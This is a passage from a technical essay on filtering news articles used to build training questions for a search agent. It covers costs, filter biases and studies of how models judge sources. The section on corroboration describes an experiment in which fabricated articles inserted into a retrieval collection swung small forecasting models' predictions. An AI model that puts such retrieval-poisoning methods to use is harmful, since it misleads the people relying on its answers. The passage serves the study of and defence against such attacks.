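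Elbouanani and colleagues also varied the answer format. In one version, GPT-4o-mini answered yes or no when asked whether a sentence was subjective. In another, it sorted sentences into "Category 1" and "Category 2". It caught 70 percent of the subjective sentences with the yes-or-no question and 47 percent with the categories.

The overall scores, 0.71 and 0.72, don't show this difference because the yes-or-no version also raised more false alarms. It would have flagged about 34 percent of the same 484 sentences, and the category version about 17 percent. Switching from the category version to the yes-or-no version could therefore double an auditor's rejection rate, even if its criteria and the quality of the feed stayed the same.

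The language of the instructions also matters. *What Makes You CLIC* found that models flagged clickbait more freely when prompted in English than in other languages. This could affect a pipeline like MindWatcher's, which works with both Chinese and English material. A developer can measure the effect without knowing which articles are good, by running two wordings of the same criteria on one batch and counting the articles on which the decisions differ. But agreement would not prove the decisions right, since both versions would keep the false 3–1 report.

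### True events that the model has never heard of

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its training cutoff. A news pipeline mostly processes later events, so the auditor reads about transfers, appointments and results that contradict what it learned. If the auditor's training text named a different coach for Harwick Town, a true report that names Ilse Marant might look like a mistake.

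Test results differ on how much the training cutoff matters. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that models were much worse at fact-checking claims newer than their training text. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found the opposite for GPT-4o, which classified 80 percent of the newer claims correctly and 73 percent of the older ones.

One reason for the disagreement may be that some newer claims are about old facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined claims published after the cutoffs of six models and found that some referred to historical events or established policies that the models could have learned about in training. The balance of true and false claims may also matter, because a model that rejects every unfamiliar claim will score well if most of the new claims are false. On a sports feed, where most reports are presumably true, the same model would wrongly reject many of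 them.

A model has little to reason from when it checks claims about sport, because general knowledge doesn't help it decide whether Harwick won 1–0 or 3–1. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a test in which a model judged 800 invented false claims about eight events after its cutoff and stated the basis for each verdict. For four of the events, including the Paris Olympics, it had no reliable basis for 55 to 63 percent of the claims. For the 2024 World Economic Forum the figure was only 17 percent, because the conspiracy theories about the forum are older than the cutoff and the model could recognise them.

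A cautious model in this position rejects many true claims. In an experiment in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash decided which claims about invented people another model should learn. It could consult a trusted source for only half of these people. In each run it approved about 2 of roughly 170 lies, but it rejected about 198 of roughly 390 true claims, almost all of which had no source. Only 1 percent of the claims it approved were false, but more than half of those it rejected were true.

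MindWatcher's auditor should reject fewer true reports than this, because it checks whether an event is complete and described in detail, not whether it can confirm the event. But it is also instructed to discard rumours, and it might class any unfamiliar transfer as one. Such mistakes would mainly affect surprising news, so the remaining questions would under-represent upsets, sudden departures and unexpected signings. An agent most needs to search when asked about these events, because its answer from memory would be wrong.

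Small models may make the opposite mistake. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested two versions of Google's Gemma 3 on events after their training cutoffs. The version with 27 billion parameters declined to answer 46 percent of the time and the one with 4 billion only 13 percent, which suggests that the smaller one more often answers when it lacks the information. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), the smallest GPT-5.4 model verified facts no better than chance, though the larger versions did better. A developer who uses a small auditor to save money may therefore get decisions that look confident but have little basis.

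### Official style and source labels

A false article can easily have the features that the auditor looks for. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how hard machine-written misinformation is to verify, includes two methods for producing false articles. In one, a model writes 200 to 400 words in an authoritative, encyclopedic style, with names, dates and statistics, and adds a credible-sounding publication and an author. In the other, the model changes one key fact in a real article and keeps everything else accurate. Applying the second method to a match report produces the report of Harwick's 3–1 win.

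Information about the source can also change a model's verdict on the same text. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) measured this in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* with a test called TRUSTSWAP. A model receives a claim and several pieces of evidence, each labelled with the reliability of its source, such as "high" or "low". It answers that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to decide, and states its confidence from 0 to 1. The researchers then swap the high and low labels, leaving the texts and source names unchanged, and run the model again. Because the model always picks its most probable next word, only the labels can account for a different answer.

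On 1,584 claims from three datasets, the swap changed 4 to 23 percent of the confident verdicts from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. A verdict counted as confident if the model's confidence was at least 0.7 before or after the swap. Veri-R1, a smaller model trained specifically to check claims, changed 16 to 50 percent of its confident verdicts.

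Most of the changes were to or from "not enough to decide". One claim was that the American immigration agency ICE had removed thousands of gang members, and the evidence was two figures from the agency's website, 5,396 and 5,872. The model answered that the evidence supported the claim when the labels were high, but that there was not enough evidence when they were low.

Complete reversals were less common, making up 13 to 40 percent of the changes on the main dataset. One involved the claim that mourners at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis had not practised social distancing. When a Facebook page's label rose from low to high, the verdict changed from "supports" to "refutes", with a confidence of 0.95 both times. The second verdict happened to be right, but the evidence had not changed.

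Su and colleagues also told the models that the evidence should decide the verdict and that the labels should affect only their confidence and whether they ask for more evidence. This increased the number of changed verdicts in 14 of 15 comparisons. For one 4-billion-parameter model, the share of changed verdicts rose from 8.9 to 20.0 percent. But this does not show that the models ignored the rule, because the same instructions advised them to ask for more evidence when only unreliable sources were available, and nearly all of that model's changes were to or from "not enough to decide".

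GRPO training made the larger Qwen3 model more sensitive to the labels, although they were not part of the reward. On the main dataset, the share of changed verdicts rose from 10.5 to 15.0 percent. One possible reason is that every training claim with a low-rated source was false, so the model could earn reward by distrusting low-rated sources.

These results don't give an error rate for MindWatcher's auditor. The auditor reads one article and decides whether to keep it, whereas the models in the experiment weighed several pieces of evidence for a claim. The Qwen3 models were also small, and the experiment changed explicit ratings, not an article's style or the name of a newspaper. *MindWatcher* does not specify whether the auditor is told which portal an article came from.

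An auditor may even be right to rely on the source. Su and colleagues treat a changed verdict as a fault because the evidence in their test should be enough to decide the matter. But an auditor cannot tell from the text of a match report whether the score is correct, so its best clue, without looking anything up, is the publisher's record. A developer would want the auditor to trust a score on a league's official site more than the same score on an unknown blog.

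The experiment gives developers who add source ratings a reason to test how those ratings affect the auditor's decisions. They could give the auditor the same articles under different portals' names and count how many decisions change. If a rating can determine whether the auditor keeps an article, a wrong or outdated rating can let in false articles.

### Fabricated sports news

Some sports sites have changed hands and no longer deserve their reputation. The website of *She Kicks*, Britain's oldest women's football magazine, has been online since 2001, but in 2026 it belonged to Clickout Media, a marketing company that uses the reputations of established websites to advertise online casinos. *AI reporters churn out error-strewn stories for football websites* (Waugh, 2026) describes the site's report on that year's Women's FA Cup final between Manchester City and Brighton. The report gave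 the score as 2–0 when it was 4–0, named the wrong scorers and included players who were not in the teams. It also named Gareth Taylor, who had left the year before, as City's manager and included apparently invented quotations from him.

The site soon removed the report, but OneFootball, another football website, had already reprinted it. Clickout later told Press Gazette (2026) that it uses AI-assisted content with "human checks and edits".

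An auditor using MindWatcher's criteria would have had little reason to discard this report if its pictures matched. The final was over, the teams were real, and the text gave a score and scorers. If a developer had put *She Kicks* on a list of authoritative portals while journalists still ran it, the crawler would have collected the report automatically, unless the report had already been removed.

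Questions about what somebody said are normally sound, but invented quotations spoil these too. Waugh found that an article on Sportscasting, another Clickout site, attributed statements to the England footballer Declan Rice that do not appear in the *British Vogue* interview it was based on. A question about who said those words would have a definite but false answer.

Much more invented sports news circulates on social media. According to Front Office Sports' *How Sports Became Ground Zero for AI Slop* (2026), the most common kinds are quotations on divisive subjects and false reports of schedule changes and players' deaths. In one case, a made-up statement about a murdered political activist, attributed to the American football player George Kittle, spread so widely that Kittle had to deny it. Alethea's *NFL Fan Free Zone* (2026) describes fake fan pages that publish such stories to earn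 advertising money. Alethea sells protection against such risks, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but journalists have documented cases independently.

Checking that a page's pictures match its text offers little protection against false stories. AAP FactCheck's *Warriors fans targeted with AI-generated fake news* traced a false story about the shooting of a rugby league club's employee. An AI-generated picture of the supposed victim appeared in several versions, with the shirt altered to suit different teams. In each version the picture would match the text, as MindWatcher's criteria require.

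The recent reports partly support *MindWatcher*'s view that sports statistics are less exposed to fake news. The common fabrications concern quotations, deaths and schedules, not scores, and they spread mostly on Facebook, which a crawler of sports portals does not visit. But an auditor would treat an invented death as a "completed event", and invented statements sometimes reach established media. Front Office Sports gives the example of a sports commentator who had to answer a question about a colleague's fake quotation on a podcast.

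The cup final shows that reported scores can be wrong too. We can't tell from one false report how common such errors are, and none of these sources counted them. Still, the case for relying on sports news now depends more on the developer keeping the list of portals up to date than on anything special about sport.

### The Nike question as a test case

The question about Cade Cunningham's Nike contract shows how hard it can be to tell whether the auditor has made a mistake. The developers don't say whether the source article passed the auditor. According to the reference answer, people expected the shoe to appear in the 2026–27 season.

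American reports agree with the answer but differ on how firm the date was. Zucker (2025), in *When Will Pistons' Cade Cunningham Get New Signature Shoe*, called it tentative. ClickOnDetroit (2025) expected the shoe in the second half of that season. In October 2026, *Every 'Halloween' Nike Basketball Sneaker Releasing in 2026* (Deng, 2026) listed a Nike collection in which eight players had their own shoes, but Cunningham's pair was still a general model, the ST Charge. This is consistent with a launch in early 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the forecast was right.

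Keeping the article would not be a false acceptance for the question as printed, which asks only for the forecast, but it could be one if the question asked when the shoe actually appeared. The auditor decides before the question is written, so the same decision can be right with one question generator and wrong with another. A developer measuring the auditor's errors has to examine the questions as well as the articles.

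The contract itself raises the opposite risk, that the auditor will reject a true story. An auditor that rejected stories relying on a single reporter would have discarded the articles by Zucker and ClickOnDetroit, which both relied on Shams Charania. But Cunningham also revealed the news himself in an interview with Kevin Durant, according to Boardroom's *Cade Cunningham Joins LeBron, Durant, Giannis with Nike Signature Shoe*. The auditor could have avoided this false rejection only by looking beyond the two articles.

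The exact date also matters for the other answers. The reference answer gives six NBA players with a Nike signature shoe contract. In July 2026, KUBE 93.3's *Spurs' Wembanyama To Get Signature Shoe* (2026) reported that Victor Wembanyama would have one too, so an agent that reads a recent page could count seven. The date in the question prevents this error but introduces a small one, because it places the renewal on 18 November, as Chinese reports did in Beijing time, while ClickOnDetroit dates it to 17 November. The difference doesn't affect these answers, but it could if a question asked for the day of an event that happened late in the evening.

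### Mistakes that several models share

Developers often add a second model to catch what the first one missed, but this helps less if both make the same mistakes. If the auditor misses 10 percent of the bad articles and a second checker independently misses 10 percent, 1 percent get past both, but if the second checker misses the same articles as the auditor, 10 percent still get through. *MindWatcher* does not state whether its auditor, question generator and judge are based on the same model.

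Using models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors are independent, because the models learn from much of the same public text and can pick up the same false or outdated claims. *The Future of Facts* compares Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4 and separately counts the cases in which both gave the same wrong verdict.

The *She Kicks* report contains an error that models could easily share. If an auditor's training text ended while Taylor managed Manchester City, the false report would match that text, and the auditor might mark a true report naming the new manager as doubtful. A question generator based on the same model could then write a question with "Gareth Taylor" as the answer, and a judge based on it would have no basis for rejecting that answer. A model with more recent training text might detect the mistake.

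The wrong score is different, because none of the models is asked to check it. Three unrelated models would accept "2–0" as easily as one model used three times, unless one of them had learned the result in training or could look it up.

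## What auditing costs and what it gains

An auditor needs one model call for every article it reads, and the developer may lose a training question for every good article it discards. In return, the developer spends nothing on questions and rollouts from the bad articles the auditor catches, and the agent doesn't learn from them. Published prices allow a rough estimate of the money involved. The effect on the agent is harder to establish, because the MindWatcher paper reports no training run without the auditor.

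### What a bad article costs

One audit call costs about $0.0002 with Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model in Anthropic's *Pricing*, or $0.008 with Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model. These estimates use the *Pricing* figure of about 2,500 tokens for an average web page, and assume 500 tokens of instructions and a 200-token verdict with a short reason. Haiku costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, while Opus costs $4 and $20. Anthropic halves these prices for jobs that can wait, such as audits, and the estimates include that discount. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Luna as Anthropic does for Haiku. An auditor that also examines pictures, as MindWatcher's does, would cost somewhat more.

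If a bad article gets through, the developer pays for everything that follows. This is an estimate for one question and one group of eight rollouts:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the question | Opus 5.5 at half price, 3,000 tokens read and 500 written | $0.011 |
| Searching | 5 searches per rollout at $5 per 1,000 | $0.20 |
| Running the agent | $0.01 per rollout | $0.08 |
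| Judging | Haiku 5.5 at full price, 500 tokens read and 50 written per rollout | $0.0006 |
| Total | | $0.29 |

Searches make up most of the bill, and their price varies widely. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) quotes Google's rate of $5 per 1,000 queries, while Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10. *OffSeeker* (2026), which estimates what other teams spent on training, assumes $1 per 1,000. It also assumes 15 searches per task for most agents, but 3.5 for one agent's early training. The figure of five searches per task used here is a guess between these two. In the Cunningham rollout, MindWatcher made two web searches.

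The cost of running the agent is the least certain item. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 54,000 questions, with eight rollouts per question and five passes through the set. The run produced about 2.2 million rollouts and took about 1,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) assumes $2 an hour for the H20, a less powerful chip. At that rate, each rollout cost about a tenth of a cent. That model did not search the web, while MindWatcher is four times as large and reads search results over several steps, so the table uses an assumed cost ten times as high, about one cent per rollout.

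The judge is cheap compared with running an agent that uses the web. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a set of test tasks for web agents, running coding agents on 300 tasks cost between $166 and $689, and judging the results cost less than $4. Cen and colleagues call their judge a "substantial extra inference cost", but their model answers without searching, so they have little other spending to compare it with.

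Bad articles also take up time. *MindWatcher* reports that most rollout time was spent waiting for tools rather than generating the agent's text.

### When an audit pays for itself

As before, $b$ is the share of bad articles in the feed, $c$ the share of those that the auditor catches, and $w$ the share of good articles that it wrongly rejects. Let $a$ be the price of one audit call and $S$ the spending saved on each bad article caught. Let $L$ be the loss on each good article discarded, meaning the value of its question for training minus what the developer would have spent on using it. The audit pays for itself if

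$$b\,c\,S > a + (1-b)\,w\,L$$

This rule leaves out the damage that a wrong reference answer does to the agent, which has no obvious price. A developer who can estimate that damage in money should add it to $S$.

The two auditors from the comparison of rejection rates illustrate the rule. Each reads 800 articles and discards 320, and with Opus either audit costs $6.40. Auditor A discards 270 bad articles, which saves $78.30 at $0.29 each, and 50 good ones. It pays for itself if the average loss on a good article is below $1.44. Auditor B discards 128 bad articles, which saves $37.12, and 192 good ones, so it pays for itself only if that average loss is below $0.16.

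Haiku costs a fortieth as much, but if it made the same decisions, the limits would rise only to $1.56 for A and $0.19 for B. The auditor's mistakes therefore matter far more than its price, so a developer has good reason to pay for the stronger model if it makes noticeably fewer.

The value of a lost article depends on whether the developer can replace it. A sports feed brings new articles every day. Auditor B reads about 1.8 articles for each good one it keeps, which costs $0.014 with Opus. The developer also spends about two cents on rollouts for the bad articles that B lets through along the way. A replacement therefore costs less than four cents, so even auditor B pays for itself. On a subject with few articles, such as a minor league in a small country, there may be no replacement, and B could easily cost more than it saves.

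The next table gives, for each price of searching, the smallest share of bad articles at which an audit is worthwhile. The figures are for an auditor that catches 90 percent of the bad articles and rejects no good ones.

| How the agent searches | Saved per bad article | Needed with Opus | Needed with Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored results only | $0.09 | 9.7% | 0.24% |
| 5 searches at $5 per 1,000 | $0.29 | 3.0% | 0.08% |
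| 15 searches at $10 per 1,000 | $1.29 | 0.7% | 0.02% |

*MTA-Agent* (2026) trains an agent on the results of tool calls saved during question writing and earlier experiments. During training, a program compares each new query with the saved ones and returns the result of the closest match, or an error if nothing is similar enough. The agent still improved on its baseline. Searches answered this way are free, so a bad article wastes less money and an expensive auditor is harder to justify.

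The rule also holds only if a bad article would otherwise reach the rollouts. In the pipeline of Chandak and colleagues, a second model checks every question against its article before training. Writing and checking the questions cost $2,200 for 248,321 articles, or just under a cent per article. If this check would have caught the bad articles, an earlier audit saves only that cent for each one. An Opus call at $0.008 would then barely pay for itself even if nearly every article were bad, while a Haiku call would pay for itself if about 2.5 percent were bad.

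But a question based on the Port Lennox rumour could pass such a check, and the developer would then pay the full $0.29. So an audit is most useful for rumours and other articles whose faults a later check would miss.

### What the discarded articles take with them

The break-even rule assumes that all good articles are interchangeable, but an auditor doesn't discard good articles at random. The news questions that remain after MindWatcher's audit have settled answers, and the agent is rewarded for stating them.

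People also ask search agents about unsettled matters. Someone who asks in January whether Reval is leaving Harwick Town needs to hear that some sites report a deal but neither club has confirmed it. An agent trained only on settled events gets no practice at giving answers like that.

Keeping the rumours would help only if the developer also wrote questions with reference answers such as "unconfirmed as of 14 January". MindWatcher's judge already has a rule for questions without an answer, so it could probably grade them. When the auditor discards rumours, it removes the material for these questions as well as for bad ones.

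### Small classifiers as auditors

The price of a model call begins to matter when a developer has very many pages. Auditing a billion of them would cost about $200,000 with Haiku and $8 million with Opus. A cheaper design uses the large model only to label a sample:

1. The large model audits perhaps 20,000 articles, which costs $160 with Opus.
2. A small model, such as BERT, learns to predict from the text whether the large model would keep an article.
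3. The small model scores all the other articles, and the developer chooses the score above which to keep them.

A lower threshold keeps more good articles and more bad ones. The developer can also send the borderline cases back to the large model.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe a well-known filter of this kind in *The FineWeb Datasets*. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 scored several hundred thousand web pages for educational value rather than reliability, and a small classifier learned to predict the scores. Filtering with this classifier reduced a collection of 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

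MindWatcher's news set is far too small to need this. If each of its 2,949 news questions came from a different article and the auditor kept 60 percent of the articles it read, it read about 4,900. Reading that many with Opus would cost about $39 at current prices, not counting pictures.

A small classifier can be at least as accurate as a large language model. A trained BERT model, for example, was better than GPT-4o at recognising clickbait. But a classifier trained on a large model's verdicts also learns that model's mistakes, and it can add its own by relying on words that are common in rejected pages. Suppose the large model rejects most transfer stories because most are rumours. The classifier may learn to reject pages containing "transfer" and "fee", including reports of confirmed transfers.

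There is evidence that text filters favour some writers over others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt OpenAI's quality filter for GPT-3 and applied it to American school newspapers. The filter favoured papers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not correspond to factual reliability, so a filter can select for a certain kind of writing without making the collection more accurate.

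Dialect can have an even larger effect. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined a filter that removed every page containing any word on a banned list. The filter removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6 percent in White-aligned English.

Both filters differed from the design above. The GPT-3 filter learned from examples of text that its developers considered good, and the other was a word list. A classifier that learns from a language model's verdicts on news might have weaker biases, or different ones. To find out, a developer could have people pick out good articles from several leagues, regions and varieties of English, then compare what share of each group the classifier rejects. Comparing rejection rates across all articles would be misleading, because some groups may contain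 more rumours.

### MindWatcher's scores

*MindWatcher* reports large gains from training as a whole. On the developers' own benchmark, the agent scored 75.35 percent, while its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored 51.41 percent when also given tools.

| Category | Questions | Base model | MindWatcher | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 373 | 51.74 | 71.31 | 19.6 |
| Animals | 351 | 54.13 | 86.04 | 31.9 |
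| Plants | 397 | 58.19 | 88.92 | 30.7 |
| People | 63 | 50.79 | 77.78 | 27.0 |
| Landmarks | 90 | 41.11 | 47.78 | 6.7 |
| Sports | 142 | 31.69 | 46.48 | 14.8 |
| All | 1,416 | 51.41 | 75.35 | 23.9 |

The auditor screened only sports news, so its effect should be clearest in the sports category. But that category had the second-smallest gain, from 45 correct answers to 66. This doesn't count against the auditor, since sports questions may be harder to improve on, especially with a search engine that fails to find the right pages. Still, most of the overall gain came from categories the auditor had little to do with.

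The sports gain can't be credited to the auditor either. The same training run included questions from private images, open datasets and the offline collection, which all gave the agent practice with its tools. An agent trained on unaudited sports news might have gained as much or more. The base model also mattered a great deal. Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking, a newer model without MindWatcher's training, scored the same 46.48 percent on sports when it had tools, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 80.28 percent.

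The sports test has another weakness. To build it, the developers adapted the method they used for the training questions, although they took the articles from different periods and combined several articles about the same event. If both sets contain the same kinds of error, an agent that has learned to repeat what sports sites report would score well even where the sites are wrong.

A direct comparison would require training two agents from the same base model, one on questions from audited articles and the other on the same number of questions from unaudited articles. Both agents would then take a test whose answers people had checked against official records. At $0.29 per question, one pass through 2,949 news questions costs about $860, so cost is not a major obstacle.

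Evaluations of other pipelines have the same gap. Cen and colleagues compare training on their finished question set with other ways of using the documents, but their main experiments do not test the document filter separately.

### OpenForesight's three training runs

The closest controlled test comes from forecasting. In December 2025, Chandak and colleagues released OpenForesight, a training set of questions about events that a model has to predict. A sample question, which they made by the same method from a later article, asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. They take each answer from a news article that reports the outcome, so the questions depend on source documents much as MindWatcher's do.

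DeepSeek-v3 wrote three questions for each of 248,321 English-language articles from *Forbes*, the *Hindustan Times*, the *Irish Times*, Deutsche Welle and CNN. A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, then checked that the article fully supported the question and answer, that the question was forward-looking, and that the answer was definite and known by the publication date.

| After this step | Questions left |
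|---|---|
| Writing three questions per article | 744,963 |
| Checking validity | 295,274 |
| Choosing the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Removing leaked answers | 150,500 |
| Removing numerical answers | 62,279 |
| Dropping events before 2024 | 52,183 |

About 40 percent of OpenForesight's articles yielded no valid question in three attempts, most often because the article did not clearly answer the question. MindWatcher's auditor also discards 40 percent of articles, but it does so before anyone writes a question, so the match is a coincidence. In the end, only 21 percent of OpenForesight's articles contributed a question.

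The rule against numerical answers removed more than half of the questions left at that stage. The rule is unrelated to reliability, and it would remove every question about the score of a match.

A leaked answer is one that appears in the question or its accompanying notes. Suppose a question asks who will coach Harwick Town from November 2024, and the background note says that Ilse Marant's appointment ended a long search. A model can copy the name instead of predicting it. More than 40 percent of the selected questions leaked their answers, even though the instructions forbade it. Llama-4-Maverick rewrote or rejected about nine tenths of these, and a program that searched for the exact answer removed the rest.

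Chandak and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B three times with the same settings:

| Training set | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 30,000 | Worse than before training |
| Leaked answers removed | 30,000 | Better than before training |
| All filters, *Forbes* only | 10,000 | Better still, with a third of the questions |

They tested the models on 207 questions from *The Guardian*, measuring accuracy and a score that also depends on the model's stated confidence. If the model gives its answer a probability $q$, a right answer scores $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one scores $-q^2$. According to *OpenForecaster*, the team's summary of the work, this score was also the training reward in the comparison. The later conference version, *Curating the Future*, reports the harm from unfiltered questions in its abstract.

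Removing leaks changed the result from harm to improvement. The researchers suspect that the model trained on unfiltered questions learned to look for the answer in the text it was given, which was useless on test questions without leaks. An auditor like MindWatcher's could not have prevented this, because the leaks arose when a model wrote the questions, and that can happen even when the source article is reliable.

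The second improvement, from leak-free to fully filtered questions, is more relevant to auditing. It suggests that questions are more useful for training when their articles clearly settle them. MindWatcher's criteria, which require completed events and verifiable details, have a similar purpose. But OpenForesight filtered individual questions, so it could keep one sound question from an article and drop two bad ones, while an auditor has to keep or discard the whole article.

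The two training sets also differed in other ways. The fully filtered questions all came from *Forbes*, so part of the improvement may be due to that outlet's articles. The filters also removed questions with numerical answers, and the test had no such questions, so the fully filtered set resembled the test more closely. With only 207 test questions, a difference of a few percentage points could be chance. A cleaner comparison would take both sets from the same outlets and keep the same types of answer.

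None of the filters tests whether an article is true. To check the finished set, Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B each question with its article, and it answered 95 percent correctly. This confirms only that the answers are in the articles.

The researchers were stricter with the questions for their final test, which a stronger model had written from other outlets. They checked these questions with Grok-4.1-fast, which could search the web and found the reference answer to 85 percent of them. The other 15 percent may include wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions and failed searches. The training questions did not get this check, so a similar share of them may be faulty.

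The comparison also gives a rough idea of how much computing time filtering saves. *OpenForecaster* estimates that leak-free questions without further filtering take about three times as much data and computing as filtered ones to reach similar performance. If that ratio held for the whole set, the 52,183 filtered questions would be about as effective as 157,000 leak-free ones. Training on that many would take some 2,000 more H100-hours, or $4,000 at $2 an hour, nearly twice what the entire training set cost to make.

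Filtering too strictly also hurts training, because it leaves less data. Llama-3.1-8B kept improving as Chandak and colleagues trained it on larger parts of the filtered set. A developer with many articles but little compute should therefore filter strictly, while one with few articles may do better to keep some doubtful ones and check their questions individually.

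## Other ways to deal with unreliable pages

A developer with too few articles to discard many can check each question instead of each page. This catches faults that arise after the auditor reads the article, such as when the question generator misreads an answer. A developer can also look for a second source that confirms a claim, or train the agent to cope with misleading pages. Each of these remedies catches some faults that an auditor misses, but not all the faults that an auditor finds.

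### Checking questions against their sources

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) strictly checks questions that combine facts from several documents. One language model writes a question, an answer and the reasoning that connects them. A program confirms that the reasoning cites at least two different web addresses. A second model then rejects the question if a single document could answer it, if an obvious search would find the answer, or if the sources don't support it. The first model receives the reason for each rejection and can try again a set number of times.

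Each remaining question goes through an answer check. Another model call receives the question and the source documents, but not the proposed answer, so it has to work out the answer from scratch and can't simply agree with the proposed one. If the two answers don't roughly match, the pipeline discards the question.

This works better than an audit for the injury report headlined "Reval out for the season". If the generator takes its answer from the headline, a checking model that reads the whole article will probably answer "three weeks". The pipeline will then discard the question but can still use the article for a better one.

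Chernogorskii, Averkiev and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGOn*, filter questions about Russian news and, unlike MindWatcher's developers, report how well their filter agrees with people. They use the questions to test systems, not to train them, but the method is similar. A language model reduces the articles to short facts, such as who voiced which cartoon character, and writes questions from them. Filters remove ungrammatical questions, questions without names, and questions that small models can answer from memory. Finally, a model with 7 billion parameters rates each question and answer on eight criteria. The researchers compared its ratings with those of human annotators on 532 examples. These are the results for the four criteria closest to the auditor's task:

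| Criterion | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The article is sufficient to answer the question | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| The question depends on the article | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| The answer is correct | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| The article allows only one answer | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Precision is the share of answers accepted by the model that people also accepted. Recall is the share of answers accepted by people that the model also accepted, so the model rejected 18 percent of the answers that people considered correct. The precision figures don't show how many bad answers the model caught. If 95 percent of the answers were correct before filtering, a filter that accepted answers at random would also have a precision of 0.95.

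Both pipelines check whether the sources support the answer, but neither checks whether the sources are true, so the false report of Harwick Town's 3–1 win over Dunmere passes both. In TRACE's answer check, the second model reads the same report and also gets "3–1". In DRAGOn, the rating model receives the article along with the question and answer, and "3–1" is correct and unique according to the article. The Port Lennox rumour passes in the same way once the question writer drops "reportedly".

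| Fault | Audit of the article | Check of the question |
|---|---|---|
| The generator misreads the article or invents an answer | Missed | Usually caught |
| The question has several answers | Missed | Often caught |
| The article repeats a rumour | Usually caught | Missed |
| The article gives a precise but false score | Missed | Missed |

Some rules in these pipelines make false claims harder to catch. DRAGOn discards any fact that already appears in Wikidata, a public database, because its questions are meant to test new information. But a newly invented claim won't be in Wikidata either, so the rule keeps it while removing facts that an independent record confirms. TRACE's verifying model rejects a question if any cited document is redundant. This makes questions harder, but it also excludes documents that only confirm another. TRACE could catch the false score only if the source documents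 included a correct report and the verifying model chose it over the false one.

DRAGOn has one safeguard that MindWatcher's developers don't describe. If it collects several versions of an article from the same address, it keeps only the latest, so a corrected report replaces the faulty one.

A developer can also check the evidence after a rollout. MiniMax (2026), the Chinese developer of the M2 models, has judge models do this for some of the rollouts it accepts for training. Such a check could reject a lucky guess about how late Ilse Marant lay awake, because no page in the rollout would support it. But it would accept "Port Lennox" from an agent that had found a copy of the rumour.

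### Agreement between sources

A second article can reveal an error that no check against the first one would find. Suppose that each outlet gets a share $e$ of scores wrong, and that two outlets which both make a mistake give the same wrong score in a share $s$ of cases. If the outlets work independently, the share of false scores among those on which they agree is

$$\frac{e^2 s}{e^2 s + (1-e)^2}$$

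If $e$ is 5 percent and $s$ is 20 percent, about one in 1,800 agreed scores is false. Requiring agreement would therefore remove nearly all the false scores that an auditor lets through.

If the second outlet copies the first, the two always agree, and 5 percent of the agreed scores are false, the same share as with one outlet. If half of the second outlet's reports are copies and half are independent, the share is 2.7 percent. Adding more copies of the same report doesn't lower the share of false scores.

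Agreement between outlets is most useful when each has its own access to the event. Two reporters who watched Harwick play Dunmere can confirm each other's score. But few people know whether a player has agreed terms with a club, and the transfer articles that Caled and Silva collected often cited one another, so ten articles about Reval's move might all rely on the same agent.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, measured how extra coverage affects language models that forecast events from the news. The forecasting systems, built on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, searched a collection of 17.4 million articles and gave a probability for the event in each of 500 questions whose outcomes were already known. Lu and Zhang then added fabricated articles that supported one outcome.

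In the main test, the fabricated articles supported "yes" on questions where the model had leaned towards "no". One article moved 56 percent of these forecasts across the 50 percent line, three moved 70 percent, five moved 74 percent and ten moved 89 percent. Part of the effect came from the additional coverage, since five balanced articles on the same subject moved 30 percent. In one case, five fabricated articles raised the forecast probability of Nice winning the 2025–26 French football league from 25 to 85 percent, and Nice did not win.

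The publisher's name made almost no difference. The average probability rose by 0.21 or 0.22 whether the articles were labeled with a major news agency, an obscure site or one of the most common outlets in the collection. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will discount a weak source just because the page names it. Explicit reliability ratings, however, changed verdicts in the TRUSTSWAP experiment.

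Lu and Zhang also had the model make a separate forecast from each article and took the median, which a few bad articles should not shift. With one fabricated article, only 18 percent of the forecasts crossed the line, close to the 12 or 13 percent that did so by chance. With five, 52 percent crossed, because most of the roughly seven forecasts then came from fabricated articles. A stricter relevance filter made the problem worse. The fabricated articles were written to fit the question, so they made up 3.7 of the 5 articles that the strict filter kept, compared with 4.1 of 10 under the looser one.

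These were small models facing deliberate deception, and larger models may be harder to mislead. But whatever the model's size, the median, like any method that follows the majority, fails when most of the articles repeat the same false claim.

Lu and Zhang recommend corroborating a claim with sources that did not get it from each other. *LaunderBench* (2026) tests whether models consider where a claim came from. One set has ten real cases in which an unsourced claim appeared on Wikipedia and other sites repeated it. In six of them, Wikipedia later cited those repetitions as evidence. When shown only the repeated claims, GPT-4o-mini accepted seven of the ten as established and Claude Opus accepted one. When also shown a page on the claim's origin, GPT-4o-mini accepted one and Opus none.

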